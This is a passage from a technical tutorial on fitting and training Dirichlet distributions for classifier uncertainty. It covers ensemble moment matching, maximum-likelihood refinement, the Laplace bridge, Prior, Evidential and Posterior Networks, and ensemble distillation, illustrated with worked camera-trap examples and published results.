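| Geometric mean | 371 | 0.0027 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| Pooled variance | 325 | 0.0031 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| No fit, raw networks | – | 0.0022 | – | 0.23 |
| No fit, corrected for ensemble size | – | 0.0027 | – | 0.29 |

The corrected values are the fairer comparison, because the fits use unbiased variances. Every rule gives B far more model uncertainty than A, but B's fitted mutual information varies by almost a factor of two between rules. Dividing by M instead of M − 1 when computing the variances raises B's pooled precision from 2.1 to 2.9.

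Averaging weights all classes equally, so the fox estimate of 10.6 raises B's precision, whereas pooling gives most weight to the wolf probability, which accounts for 63% of the total variance.

Equal weights become a serious problem when there are many irrelevant classes. Suppose the survey adds badgers, and for picture B the networks give the badger an average probability of one in a million, with an equal standard deviation. The badger's precision estimate is then about a million. The average over the four classes rises from 4.7 to about 250,000, and B's mutual information drops from 0.18 nats to less than 0.00001, although the networks disagree about wolf and dog as much as before. The geometric mean rises to 72, while the pooled precision stays at 2.1. In a problem with a hundred classes, dozens are this irrelevant for almost every input, so pooling is the safer default. Franzen and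 Pourkamali-Anaraki plot their fitted variances on a logarithmic axis because many are very small and they differ by several orders of magnitude. Equal weighting may be one reason for that.

### What the scatter says about the fit

If the networks' outputs came from a Dirichlet, the class estimates would differ only by sampling error. With five networks that error is large, because the standard error of a variance computed from five roughly normal values is about 70% of the variance. The spread from 249 to 639 for A is therefore not surprising. B's estimates are further apart, but with so few networks, chance could explain part of that spread too.

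Correlations give better evidence. In a Dirichlet, the covariance of two class probabilities is −μ̄i μ̄j/(α0 + 1), which is always negative. With a mean of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the correlation between dog and fox must be −0.33, whatever the precision. Among B's five networks it is +0.92, which no Dirichlet can represent. The networks that give wolf a lower probability give both dog and fox higher ones, so the disagreement is mainly over wolf against the other two classes.

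The single precision also fixes how much each class contributes to the mutual information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* assigns each class a share of σk²/(2μ̄k), which is its term in the variance approximation of mutual information. For a Dirichlet, this equals (1 − μ̄k)/(2(α0 + 1)), so rare classes always get the largest shares:

| Share of mutual information, B | Wolf | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
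| Five networks | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Any Dirichlet with the same mean | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Someone who used the fitted Dirichlet to find out which species confuses the networks would pick the fox, the one they agree on most.

The fit can also be poor when the class estimates agree. In the earlier ten-network version of B, all three estimates are exactly 3 if the variances use the divisor M, but the mutual information is 0.22 nats for the networks and 0.26 for the matching Dirichlet. The two differ because expected entropy depends on the whole shape of the distribution, which the first two moments don't determine.

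### Refining the fit by maximum likelihood

Moment matching is often only a starting point. The maximum-likelihood fit is the Dirichlet under which the observed vectors have the highest density. It has no closed form, but Minka describes a simple iteration. At the maximum, the expected logarithm of each class probability equals its average over the networks:

ψ(αk) − ψ(α0) = (ln μk(1) + … + ln μk(M)) / M.

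The algorithm computes the right-hand side once. It then repeatedly inserts the current α0 and solves for new values of αk, which requires inverting the digamma function ψ. Minka recommends doing this with Newton's method, which reaches fourteen digits of precision in five steps from a good starting guess. Each round maximizes a lower bound that equals the likelihood at the current parameters, so the likelihood never decreases. Because the likelihood has only one maximum, the iteration can't get stuck at a lesser local maximum.

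When the fit for B starts from the pooled fit, each round closes about a fifth of the remaining gap. After 20 rounds the precision has risen from 2.1 to about 3.8, close to its final value. The result is roughly Dir(1.72, 1.14, 0.98), with a mutual information of 0.22 nats. Its mean is (0.45, 0.30, 0.26) rather than (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), because maximum likelihood matches average logarithms, not average probabilities. This change in the mean raises the total uncertainty from 1.03 to 1.07 nats.

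Logarithms also make the maximum-likelihood fit sensitive to tiny probabilities. Suppose network 1 assigns the fox 0.0001 instead of 0.05 on picture B and adds the difference to the dog's probability. The pooled precision barely changes, from 2.14 to 2.15, but the maximum-likelihood precision falls from 3.8 to 2.7. Softmax outputs often include values like 0.0001, and few users care whether the true number is ten times larger.

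Minka also gives a closed-form approximation that keeps the ensemble's mean:

α0 ≈ (K − 1) / (2D),

where D is the average KL divergence KL(μ̄ ‖ μ) from the mean vector to the networks' vectors. This is the divergence behind mutual information with its arguments swapped. For B it gives a precision of 3.3.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested whether refinement helps. They trained 50 ResNet-18 image classifiers on each of four data sets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes), DermaMNIST (seven kinds of skin lesion) and APTOS 2019 (five grades of diabetic eye disease). They fitted Dirichlets to the first 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 networks, with and without 20 rounds of refinement. Refinement slightly improved accuracy, but only in the smallest ensembles. It did not improve the likelihood of the true labels and often reduced it. On CIFAR-100, the refined predictions were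 underconfident. On DermaMNIST they were sometimes better calibrated, but neither method had a consistent advantage.

These tests reveal little about the spread of the Dirichlet, because accuracy, confidence and the likelihood of a label depend only on its mean. Moment matching keeps the ensemble's mean, so it scores the same as ordinary averaging, and its improvement with more networks is the usual benefit of a larger ensemble. Refinement did worse because it moves the mean. The experiment shows that refinement isn't worth the extra computation, but it doesn't show which method gives the better precision.

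### Abstaining on skin images

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki did use the spread in a further experiment, on DermaMNIST. The classifier abstained whenever the total variance of the fitted Dirichlet exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate calibration images so that about 10% of the predictions the classifier kept there were wrong, then applied it to 1,002 test images. They repeated this for comparison with two single evidential networks, trained with different losses.

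| Model | Accuracy on all 1,002 | Images kept | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet fitted to 50 networks | 79.7% | 701 | 89.9% |
| Evidential network, digamma loss | 76.1% | 634 | 91.3% |
| Evidential network, squared-error loss with exponential evidence | 75.2% | 559 | 91.4% |

The ensemble kept more images and was slightly less accurate on them. Compared with the digamma network, it kept 67 more, which added about 51 correct answers and 16 errors. It also separated rare classes better. Its F1 score on the kept images, averaged over classes, was 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for the evidential networks.

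But the experiment compared 50 networks with one. The ensemble was already more accurate before any abstention, and averaging its predictions could explain much of its advantage. The experiment needed a baseline that used the raw variance of the same 50 networks, without a Dirichlet. Under the pooled rule, that baseline would give exactly the same ranking as the fit, since the two total variances are equal. The averaging rule that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used can change the ranking (for B, it shrinks the total variance from 0.198 to 0.108). Their experiment supports abstaining based on ensemble disagreement, but it can't show whether fitting a Dirichlet improves the ranking.

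### Inputs on which the fit breaks down

The procedure works poorly at both extremes of agreement. If all networks output the same vector, every variance is zero and every precision estimate is infinite, so there are no valid estimates to average. The precision should then be very large, and a program has to set it explicitly to a chosen cap.

Strong disagreement is a more serious problem because it can make the estimated precision negative, which is impossible for a Dirichlet. *Not Just How Much, But Where* gives μ̄k(1 − μ̄k) as the upper bound on the variance of a probability. That bound holds for the variance with divisor M, but the unbiased variance can exceed it by a factor of up to M/(M − 1). If two networks are each certain of a different class, the unbiased variance for each of those classes is 0.5, and the estimated precision is 0.25/0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

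Fortini and colleagues cap the total variance just below its maximum, which leaves a small positive precision. This is reasonable because such a Dirichlet puts nearly all its mass at the corners of the simplex. Dropping invalid estimates can instead produce a large precision. Suppose two networks output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.02). The precision estimates for wolf and dog are both about −0.5, so they are dropped. The estimate for fox, 294, is kept because both networks give fox a similar, low probability. The fitted mutual information is then only 0.003 nats, which makes a near-total conflict look like the near agreement on picture A. The raw outputs have a mutual information of 0.63 nats, close to the limit of 0.69 for two networks.

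This exact reversal requires a small ensemble or very confident networks, but small ensembles bias the averaging rule in other cases too. Precision depends on one over the variance, so underestimating the variance raises the precision more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For normally distributed values, the average of one over the estimated variance is (M − 1)/(M − 3) times the true value, which is a factor of two for five networks and 1.04 for fifty. Pooling reduces the bias because it adds the variances before dividing.

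Adding more networks doesn't help if the outputs have two peaks. On picture B, networks 1 and 3 favour wolf, and networks 2 and 4 favour dog. A Dirichlet can have a single peak inside the simplex or pile up at the edges and corners, but it can't have two peaks inside. The pooled fit, Dir(1.07, 0.64, 0.43), therefore piles up at the edges. It gives a probability of 36% to vectors in which the fox has less than a 5% chance, although all five networks give the fox at least 5%.

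### When a fit is worth making

The networks' raw outputs are enough to rank inputs by uncertainty. Fitting a Dirichlet adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution and, as B shows, can change the result considerably.

Fitting a Dirichlet can save storage. With 50 networks and a thousand classes, an archive of past predictions needs 50,000 numbers per input before fitting and a thousand after. But every network must still be stored and run before the fit can start. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) describes the memory and computation this takes as a serious challenge for large models. Avoiding that burden requires distillation, in which a single network learns to reproduce the ensemble's distribution.

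A density is also useful for estimating things that can't be estimated from a few points. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, let a classifier return several labels when it can't separate them. In a Dirichlet, each class probability follows a beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet. Their rule starts with the most probable class and keeps adding the next one as long as the two beta distributions overlap enough. Five networks are too few to estimate this overlap well without assuming a shape for the distribution. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, the network's top label was right 74.4% of the time, while the list contained the right label 79.7% of the time, with 1.7 labels on average. But longer lists are bound to be right more often, and Hobbhahn and colleagues don't report results for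 lists of the same average length chosen without using the uncertainty.

Moment matching is best suited to a model that supplies a mean and a variance but no sample of vectors. Fortini and colleagues work with such a model, TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows, it outputs class probabilities for a new row without further training. It isn't an ensemble, and users can't easily retrain it to make one.

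Instead, Fortini and colleagues feed it the first row of the table, then the first two, and so on up to n rows, and record how much each added row changes the prediction. If Δk is the change in a class's probability when row k arrives, they estimate the variance of that probability as

(1² Δ1² + 2² Δ2² + … + n² Δn²) / n².

They prove a central limit theorem showing that the probability the model would settle on with unlimited data is approximately normal, centered on the current prediction with this variance. A normal distribution can extend below zero or above one, where entropy is undefined, so they match a Dirichlet to the mean and the pooled variance. The closed formula then gives expected entropy. They considered using the variance approximation of mutual information directly, but it becomes unstable for probabilities near zero or one and can make expected entropy negative. They acknowledge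 that another family with the same mean and variance would give slightly different entropies, though the difference vanishes as the variance shrinks.

On synthetic data, the results mostly look right. In a problem with one input variable, the share of model uncertainty fell as the table grew, and data uncertainty was highest near the boundary between the classes. But in two-dimensional problems, the method found little model uncertainty far from all the data. TabPFN predicts nearly equal class probabilities there, and its predictions hardly change as rows are added. The fitted distribution therefore resembles Dir(50, 50, 50), when it should be flat for an input unlike the training data. The Dirichlet fit doesn't cause this problem, since it accurately reproduces the small variance in the predictions. Fortini and colleagues also couldn't check the conditions of their theorem on TabPFN, and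 they assume the rate at which its predictions settle.

### From Gaussian scores to a Dirichlet

Some Bayesian methods produce a Gaussian distribution over the network's raw scores, before the softmax. The resulting distribution over class probabilities has no closed-form mean, so users normally draw many samples and average them. The Laplace bridge skips the sampling by mapping the Gaussian straight to a Dirichlet. Hobbhahn and colleagues brought it to neural networks from work by MacKay in 1998. If score k has mean mk and variance vk, then

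αk = (1/vk) × (1 − 2/K + exp(mk) × (exp(−m1) + … + exp(−mK)) / K²).

The bridge formula comes from inverting a Gaussian approximation to a Dirichlet. Written in terms of the scores, a Dirichlet density has a single peak and looks fairly Gaussian, even if some parameters are below one, so a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature approximates it. The inverse can't be exact because a Gaussian over K scores has many more parameters than a Dirichlet, and the formula ignores all covariances between scores.

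The bridge is much faster than sampling. For the CIFAR-10 test set, Hobbhahn and colleagues needed 8.2 seconds to draw 1,000 samples per image and 0.014 seconds to apply the bridge, while running the network took 0.45 seconds. The bridge distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones about as well as sampling did. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) builds on this method.

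Sources disagree on the quality of the bridge's probabilities. The documentation of the software library *laplax* (2025) says the bridge often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when variances are large, while Mucsányi and colleagues say it severely underperforms sampling. The formula itself gives reason for caution, because it can shift the mean probabilities however small the variance is. If the mean scores correspond to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and all have the same variance, the resulting Dirichlet has mean (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). With a hundred classes, a top score 10 above all the others corresponds to a softmax probability of 99.6%, but the bridge reduces this to 69%.

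Hobbhahn and colleagues' results show the same tendency. Their CIFAR-100 network classified 76.6% of test images correctly, and its average confidence was 76% with sampling but 59% with the bridge. They derived a condition under which more variance in a score means more variance in the fitted probability. It held for 99.8% of test images for the CIFAR-10 network, but for only 17% when the CIFAR-100 network was given images of house numbers, although they note that the approximation isn't necessarily bad when the condition fails. The bridge therefore seems suitable for ranking inputs, but less suitable for estimating class probabilities when there are many classes.

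Lu and colleagues use a different approximation that avoids sampling but yields only the mean prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues instead change the network, replacing the exponential in the softmax with a bounded function, such as the sigmoid, whose mean and variance under a Gaussian have accurate formulas. They then fit the Dirichlet by moment matching, setting its precision to the geometric mean of the per-class estimates.

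## Training a network to output the Dirichlet directly

A Dirichlet network outputs the concentration parameters directly, which takes less computation than running an ensemble. Its architecture is nearly the same as an ordinary classifier's, and the hard part is the training objective. A training set contains one label per picture and no distributions over class probabilities, and ordinary cross-entropy does not determine the precision. The four methods below get the missing information from hand-set targets, a penalty on unsupported evidence, the density of the training data, or the spread of an existing ensemble.

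### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales set the targets by hand in their Prior Networks of 2018. The parameters are αk = exp(zk), where zk is the raw score for class k. For a training picture with a known label, the target is a sharp Dirichlet at that label's corner, for example Dir(101, 1, 1) for a wolf. For outside data, meaning pictures that belong to none of the classes, the target is the flat Dir(1, 1, 1). Training minimizes KL(target ‖ network's Dirichlet), averaged over each set of data and then added up. For a target with parameters β and a network output α, the divergence has a closed form:

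KL = ln Γ(β0) − ln Γ(α0) + Σ (ln Γ(αk) − ln Γ(βk)) + Σ (βk − αk)(ψ(βk) − ψ(β0)).

The camera-trap team would therefore need other pictures, such as badgers, deer and empty forest. Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as outside data for a CIFAR-10 network. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they generated artificial images around the edge of the digit data. The precision of the sharp targets is also a free choice. They set it to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST, and for CIFAR-10 they added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

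### Reversing the divergence

The targets work well as long as similar pictures have the same label. Suppose instead that among training pictures as blurred as input A, 50% are labelled wolf, 30% dog and 20% fox. On average, the network then has to match a mixture of three sharp Dirichlets, one in each corner. This divergence becomes very large if the network's density is low where the target has mass, so the best single Dirichlet spreads across all three corners.

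The numerical solution is about Dir(0.27, 0.21, 0.19). Its precision is 0.68, lower than the flat Dirichlet's 3, and its mean is (0.40, 0.32, 0.29) instead of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Its mutual information is 0.65 nats, more than twice the flat Dirichlet's 0.265. By mutual information, A would look less familiar than a picture from the outside data, even though the training set contains plenty of pictures like A.

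Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, identified this problem and swapped the arguments, so that the loss became KL(network's Dirichlet ‖ target). The target now enters only through the logarithm of its density. Averaging the logarithms of several Dirichlet densities averages their exponents, which gives another Dirichlet, up to a constant. The effective target for A is

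0.5 × (101, 1, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 101, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 1, 101) = (51, 31, 21).

This has a single peak, almost the right mean and a mutual information of about 0.01 nats.

Without any added cross-entropy, the original loss gave a 14.7% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5% for the reversed loss and 8.0% for an ordinary network. The reversed loss also had a lower error rate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, 28.1% compared with 30.4%. Malinin and Gales report no CIFAR-100 result for the original loss.

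Performance still depends heavily on the choice of outside data. When trained with TinyImageNet, which contains small pictures of objects, as outside data, the CIFAR-100 network perfectly separated its own test images from LSUN's pictures of rooms and other scenes. Its AUROC against CIFAR-10 images was only 57.8, where chance is 50, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 76.5.

### What the 2018 tests showed

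In their first tests, Malinin and Gales tried to separate CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using uncertainty scores. The entropy of an ordinary softmax output reached an AUROC of 90.8, the entropy of the Prior Network's mean reached 98.2, and the differential entropy of its Dirichlet reached 98.5. So 7.4 of the 7.7 points gained came from the training, which included CIFAR-100 as outside data, and only 0.3 came from measuring the spread of the Dirichlet. An ordinary softmax network trained to give uniform predictions on the same outside data would have been a fairer baseline.

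Malinin and Gales suspected that the scores agreed because the classes in these data sets hardly overlap. So they made the digits ambiguous by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to pixel values between −1 and 1, in both training and testing. The unfamiliar images came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Model and score | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, noisy images |
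|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

An AUROC of 22.3 is far below chance. In about 78% of pairs, the noisy digit had higher mutual information than the noisy Omniglot character, so the score usually ranked the familiar image as the less familiar one.

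The direction of the divergence probably explains this. The MNIST network used the original loss with no cross-entropy added, and noise made its labels ambiguous, as with picture A. The resulting Dir(0.27, 0.21, 0.19) has higher mutual information than the flat Dirichlet but much lower differential entropy (−4.2 against −0.69), so only differential entropy ranks the two correctly. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales found the same reversal on artificial three-class data. With the original loss, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data, and with the reversed loss it was low inside the data and high outside it.

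So the noisy MNIST result is weak evidence against mutual information in general. Differential entropy did well here partly because it is low, indicating certainty, when mass is concentrated in the corners, and this happened to cancel the fault in the loss.

### Evidential networks

The evidential networks of Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, need no outside data. A ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns each raw score into an amount of evidence ek, and the parameters are

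αk = ek + 1.

A network that assigns no evidence to any class therefore outputs the flat Dirichlet. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, the output is Dir(41, 1, …, 1), and the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2.

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses. If y is the correct class, they are

- marginal likelihood: ln α0 − ln αy
- expected cross-entropy: ψ(α0) − ψ(αy)
- expected squared error: (1 − μ̄y)² + Σ μ̄k² over the other classes + Σ μ̄k(1 − μ̄k)/(α0 + 1) over all classes.

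The first loss is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the mean. The second, often called the digamma loss, averages the cross-entropy over the whole Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales show that it is approximately the first loss plus (1 − μ̄y)/(2αy), so larger parameters reduce it even when the mean stays the same. Sensoy and colleagues chose the third because the other two gave excessively high evidence and less stable results in their experiments.

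However, squared error also favors high precision. If the label is wolf, the loss is 0.436 for Dir(5, 3, 2) and 0.386 for Dir(50, 30, 20), which has the same mean. To limit this, Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. The penalty is the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet, with the correct class's parameter set to one, from the flat Dirichlet. It is 0.55 for Dir(5, 3, 2) and 3.52 for Dir(50, 30, 20). Its weight rises from zero to one over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), because a strong penalty at the start could push the network to the flat Dirichlet before it has learned to classify.

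The penalty has the side effect of flattening the Dirichlet for ambiguous pictures such as A, because any evidence for wolf counts as wrong whenever the label is dog or fox. At full weight and with labels in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, the expected loss is lowest near Dir(1.27, 1.05, 1), which is almost flat. The mutual information is 0.24 nats, 92% of the value for a flat Dirichlet, even though the class odds for such pictures are well known. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the evidence to shrink to zero for examples that the network can't classify correctly. A Prior Network with the reversed loss instead gives A a sharp Dirichlet in the middle of the simplex, so the mutual information is low.

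Another weakness comes from ReLU. If all raw scores for a picture are negative, the evidence and the gradient are both zero, so the network can't learn from that picture. Many later versions use smoother functions instead.

In the original tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and tested it on letters, and trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. The evidential network's predictions on unfamiliar images were closer to maximum entropy than those of a plain network, dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on the five known CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, compared with 76% for the plain network and 84% for dropout. But Sensoy and colleagues used the entropy of the mean for every method to keep the comparison fair, so the tests don't show whether the Dirichlet's spread adds anything.

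### Posterior Networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, took the reading of parameters as counts more literally. Their network first maps the picture to a point z in a space with few dimensions, called the latent space. For each class, a density model then estimates how densely the training examples of that class lie around z. The parameters are

αk = 1 + Nk × p(z | k),

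where Nk is the number of training examples in class k, and p(z | k) is the density.

Suppose the survey has 1,000 wolves, 600 dogs and 400 foxes. If all three densities are 0.05 at the point for A, the output is Dir(51, 31, 21). If they are 0.0005 at the point for B, the output is Dir(1.5, 1.3, 1.2), which is close to flat.

The density model is a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps. Its density always integrates to one, so raising it around the training examples lowers it elsewhere. A Prior Network's precision has no such constraint, so it can take any value on inputs far from both its training data and its outside data.

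The pseudo-counts over the whole latent space add up to the size of the training set, but the count at one point depends on the scale of that space. If the encoder halved every distance in a six-dimensional space, all densities would rise 64-fold. The constraint also can't help if the encoder maps an unfamiliar animal to the same place as the wolves.

The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus 0.00001 times the Dirichlet's differential entropy. The encoder and the density models train together. The simplest flow adds about 80 parameters per class, compared with 138 million parameters in the VGG-16 image classifier, one of the encoders Charpentier and colleagues used.

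They tested which components matter on Sensorless Drive, a data set of 49 measurements with eleven classes, two of which they left out of training. The scores below are the AUC-PR for separating known from left-out classes by precision.

| Version | Accuracy on known classes | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 88.7 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the loss | 96.6% | 82.6 |
| Density model added after training the encoder | 98.4% | 71.8 |
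| No density model | 55.4% | 31.2 |

The density model clearly matters most. The comparison with Prior Networks is less convincing, because Charpentier and colleagues used random noise as the Prior Networks' outside data in most tests. On MNIST, they also tried Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the outside data. This raised the Prior Network's AUC-PR for separating digits from Japanese characters from 53.8 to 78.1, still well below the Posterior Network's 94.6. For separating digits from clothing, which was in its training data, the Prior Network scored 100.0 and the Posterior Network 97.2. On CIFAR-10, their VGG-16 Prior Network with the reversed loss classified only 64.8% of images correctly, while Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% a year earlier. The Posterior Network's large lead on CIFAR-10 may be due in large part to a badly trained Prior Network.

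### Distilling the spread of an ensemble

A team that already has an ensemble can use it as a teacher. Ordinary distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, kept the disagreement by training a Prior Network on the separate predictions:

1. Run all M networks on every training picture and store their probability vectors.
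2. Have the new network output αk = exp(zk) for the same picture.
3. Minimize the average of −ln Dir(μ(m); α) over the M vectors.

For a single picture, the maximum-likelihood fit minimizes this loss. For input B, that fit was Dir(1.72, 1.14, 0.98). Because the new network learns a function of the picture, it can also output a Dirichlet for new pictures without running the ensemble.

Training is difficult at first because the ensemble's predictions on its own training data lie mostly in the corners of the simplex, where the untrained network's Dirichlet has little density. Malinin and colleagues therefore divided the raw scores of both the ensemble and the network by a temperature above one, which moves their distributions towards the centre, and lowered the temperature to one during training. They found this schedule essential on images.

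Distilling an ensemble of 100 networks into one gave an error rate of 7.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.0% for a single ordinary network and 6.2% for the ensemble. The distilled network's mutual information separated CIFAR-100 images from LSUN scenes with an AUROC of 83.8, compared with 75.6 for a single network's entropy and 88.4 for the ensemble.

Part of the gap arises because the ensemble's members disagree less on the training pictures than on new ones. In an artificial problem with three spiral-shaped classes, the distilled network had patches of low mutual information far from the data. These disappeared when Malinin and colleagues also trained it on the ensemble's predictions for points from a ring around the spirals. Adding pictures from another data set raised the CIFAR-100 score from 83.8 to 86.5. Unlike a Prior Network's outside data, the extra examples don't have to be marked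 as unfamiliar, because the ensemble's predictions serve as the targets.

On unfamiliar images, the distilled network's uncertainty was higher than the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's predictions on these images don't follow a Dirichlet distribution, and that the distilled network outputs a wider Dirichlet to cover them all. The higher uncertainty did little harm to the ranking of inputs, but it makes the absolute values unreliable.

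### Thousands of classes

The likelihood loss breaks down when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the problem to the gradient for the raw score of class k:

αk × (ψ(αk) − ψ(α0) − average of ln μk over the networks).

In the paper's example, an untrained network outputs a flat Dirichlet, and the target gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest among the others. With a thousand classes, the gradient is −7.5 for the top class and 8.6 for each of the other 999. The improbable classes' combined gradient is about 8,600, more than a thousand times the size of the top class's. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the two would be equal in size. The likelihood loss therefore mainly trains the network to distinguish tiny probabilities, such as one in ten million from one in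 a hundred million.

Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the ensemble's separate predictions for each input with a single target, a proxy Dirichlet. They fit it using the ensemble's mean and Minka's closed-form estimate of the precision, then added one to every parameter. The student also adds one to its parameters, and it minimizes the reversed KL divergence to this proxy. The forward divergence has the same gradient problem as the likelihood.

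Adding 1 to each concentration parameter makes training more stable but changes the target. For input B, it raises the estimated precision from 3.3 to 6.3, and the mutual information is 0.14 nats instead of the ensemble's 0.23.

They tested the method on ImageNet, with ten networks as teachers, and on English-to-German translation with a vocabulary of 40,000 word pieces. Neither the likelihood loss nor the forward divergence began to converge on either task. The table shows how well each model separated normal from unfamiliar inputs. The measure of spread is the average KL divergence that Minka's precision estimate also uses.

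| Unfamiliar input | Single network, entropy | Ensemble, spread | Distilled network, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, unfamiliar objects | 50.7 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 83.0 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Translation, scrambled sentences | 80.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Translation, German input | 32.8 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Translation, French input | 27.1 | 73.6 | 60.1 |

The distilled network kept much of the ensemble's advantage in translation but lost most of it on ImageNet-O. The proxy Dirichlets themselves scored 62.9 there, so the loss occurred because the network failed to predict them for unfamiliar pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 77.1%, compared with 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for the ensemble.

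### A training collapse that looks well calibrated

Evidential networks also have trouble with many classes. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained two of them on CIFAR-100 from random initialization, with squared error and a KL penalty. In the successful run, the penalty's weight grew steadily throughout training. Without this increase, accuracy fell to 1%, the chance level for a hundred classes, while the average Dirichlet precision rose to about ten million.

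The squared-error part of the loss favors this growth in precision, although a penalty that is too strong should produce a flat Dirichlet with a precision of 100. For equal class probabilities, this part falls from 0.9998 at a precision of 100 to 0.9900 at ten million because the variance term vanishes, so the network can lower it without learning anything about the pictures.

The collapsed network also had the lower calibration error, 0.0025 against 0.075. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a network that gives every class a probability of about 1% and is right 1% of the time has almost no calibration error.

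The entropy split would be just as misleading here. Total uncertainty is at its maximum of 4.605 nats and mutual information is about 0.000005, so nearly all the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty, as if the model were sure that the pictures are impossible to classify. The total variance is also nearly the same for every input, so a threshold on it can't separate right from wrong predictions.

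### Which design choices matter

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also compared six evidential settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the two medical data sets, with ten training runs for each setting, each starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU, and its adaptive version adds two learned parameters per class.

| Setting | Loss | Penalty | Evidence function | Added to evidence |
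|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | squared error | none | softplus | nothing |
| Clamped | squared error | KL | softplus | nothing |
| Adaptive | squared error | KL | adaptive softplus | nothing |
| Plus one | squared error | KL | softplus | 1 |
| Exponential | squared error | KL | exponential | 1 |
| Digamma | expected cross-entropy | ln(1 + α0) | softplus | 1 |

No setting was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the rate of confident errors (wrong predictions with confidence above 0.8) was lowest for the clamped setting, at 5.3%, and highest for the exponential setting, at 18.2%. On the skin images of DermaMNIST, the exponential setting had the lowest rate and was well calibrated, while the digamma setting did worst. These differences often didn't show up in accuracy alone.

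On CIFAR-100, settings that did not add one to each class's evidence generally gave the true labels a higher likelihood. This may be because, with the one added, a network needs far more evidence to give one class a probability of 0.9 when the others have none: 17 units with three classes, but 890 with a hundred.

Some neighbouring rows of the table differ in only one respect, so they can be compared directly. The digamma setting changes both the loss and the penalty, so its poor results can't be attributed to either alone. As in the tests of maximum-likelihood refinement, these measures give no information about the precision.

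The evidence is clearest for a few larger choices. Reversing the divergence halved the error rate of Prior Networks on CIFAR-10, Posterior Networks failed without their density model, and a network trained on CIFAR-100 collapsed without the gradual penalty. The best evidence function seems to depend on the data set. Some of the older methods remain in use. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes both the likelihood loss and the proxy target, and justifies the proxy target by the slow convergence of the likelihood loss when there are many classes. Other recent work changes the distribution itself, such as Yoon and Kim's mixture of Dirichlets (2026).

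### Choosing a recipe and spotting a failed run

The recipes differ mainly in what they require before and during training.

| Recipe | Parameters | Loss | Needed besides labelled data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | exp(zk) | reversed KL to sharp or flat targets | outside data | finding suitable outside data |
| Evidential network | evidence + 1 | expected squared error + KL penalty | nothing | tuning the penalty and evidence function |
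| Posterior Network | 1 + Nk × density | expected cross-entropy − small entropy term | nothing | training a density model per class |
| Distillation by likelihood | exp(zk) | −ln density of the ensemble's predictions | an ensemble; extra unlabelled data help | training and running the ensemble first |
| Distillation by proxy | exp(zk) + 1 | reversed KL to a fitted Dirichlet | an ensemble | the same, but suited to many classes |

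Distillation is the natural choice for the survey team because it already has five networks. Unlabelled pictures from the camera traps can serve as extra data. A team with no trained networks could try an evidential network first because it is the simplest to set up, but it should expect the network to treat blurred pictures as unfamiliar. Successful training doesn't show whether the precision that any of these networks learns reflects a real lack of knowledge.

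A failed run is often easy to recognize from a few numbers:

- **Accuracy near chance while the precision keeps growing.** This is the CIFAR-100 collapse. The loss may still be falling and the calibration error may look excellent, so neither is a safe check by itself.
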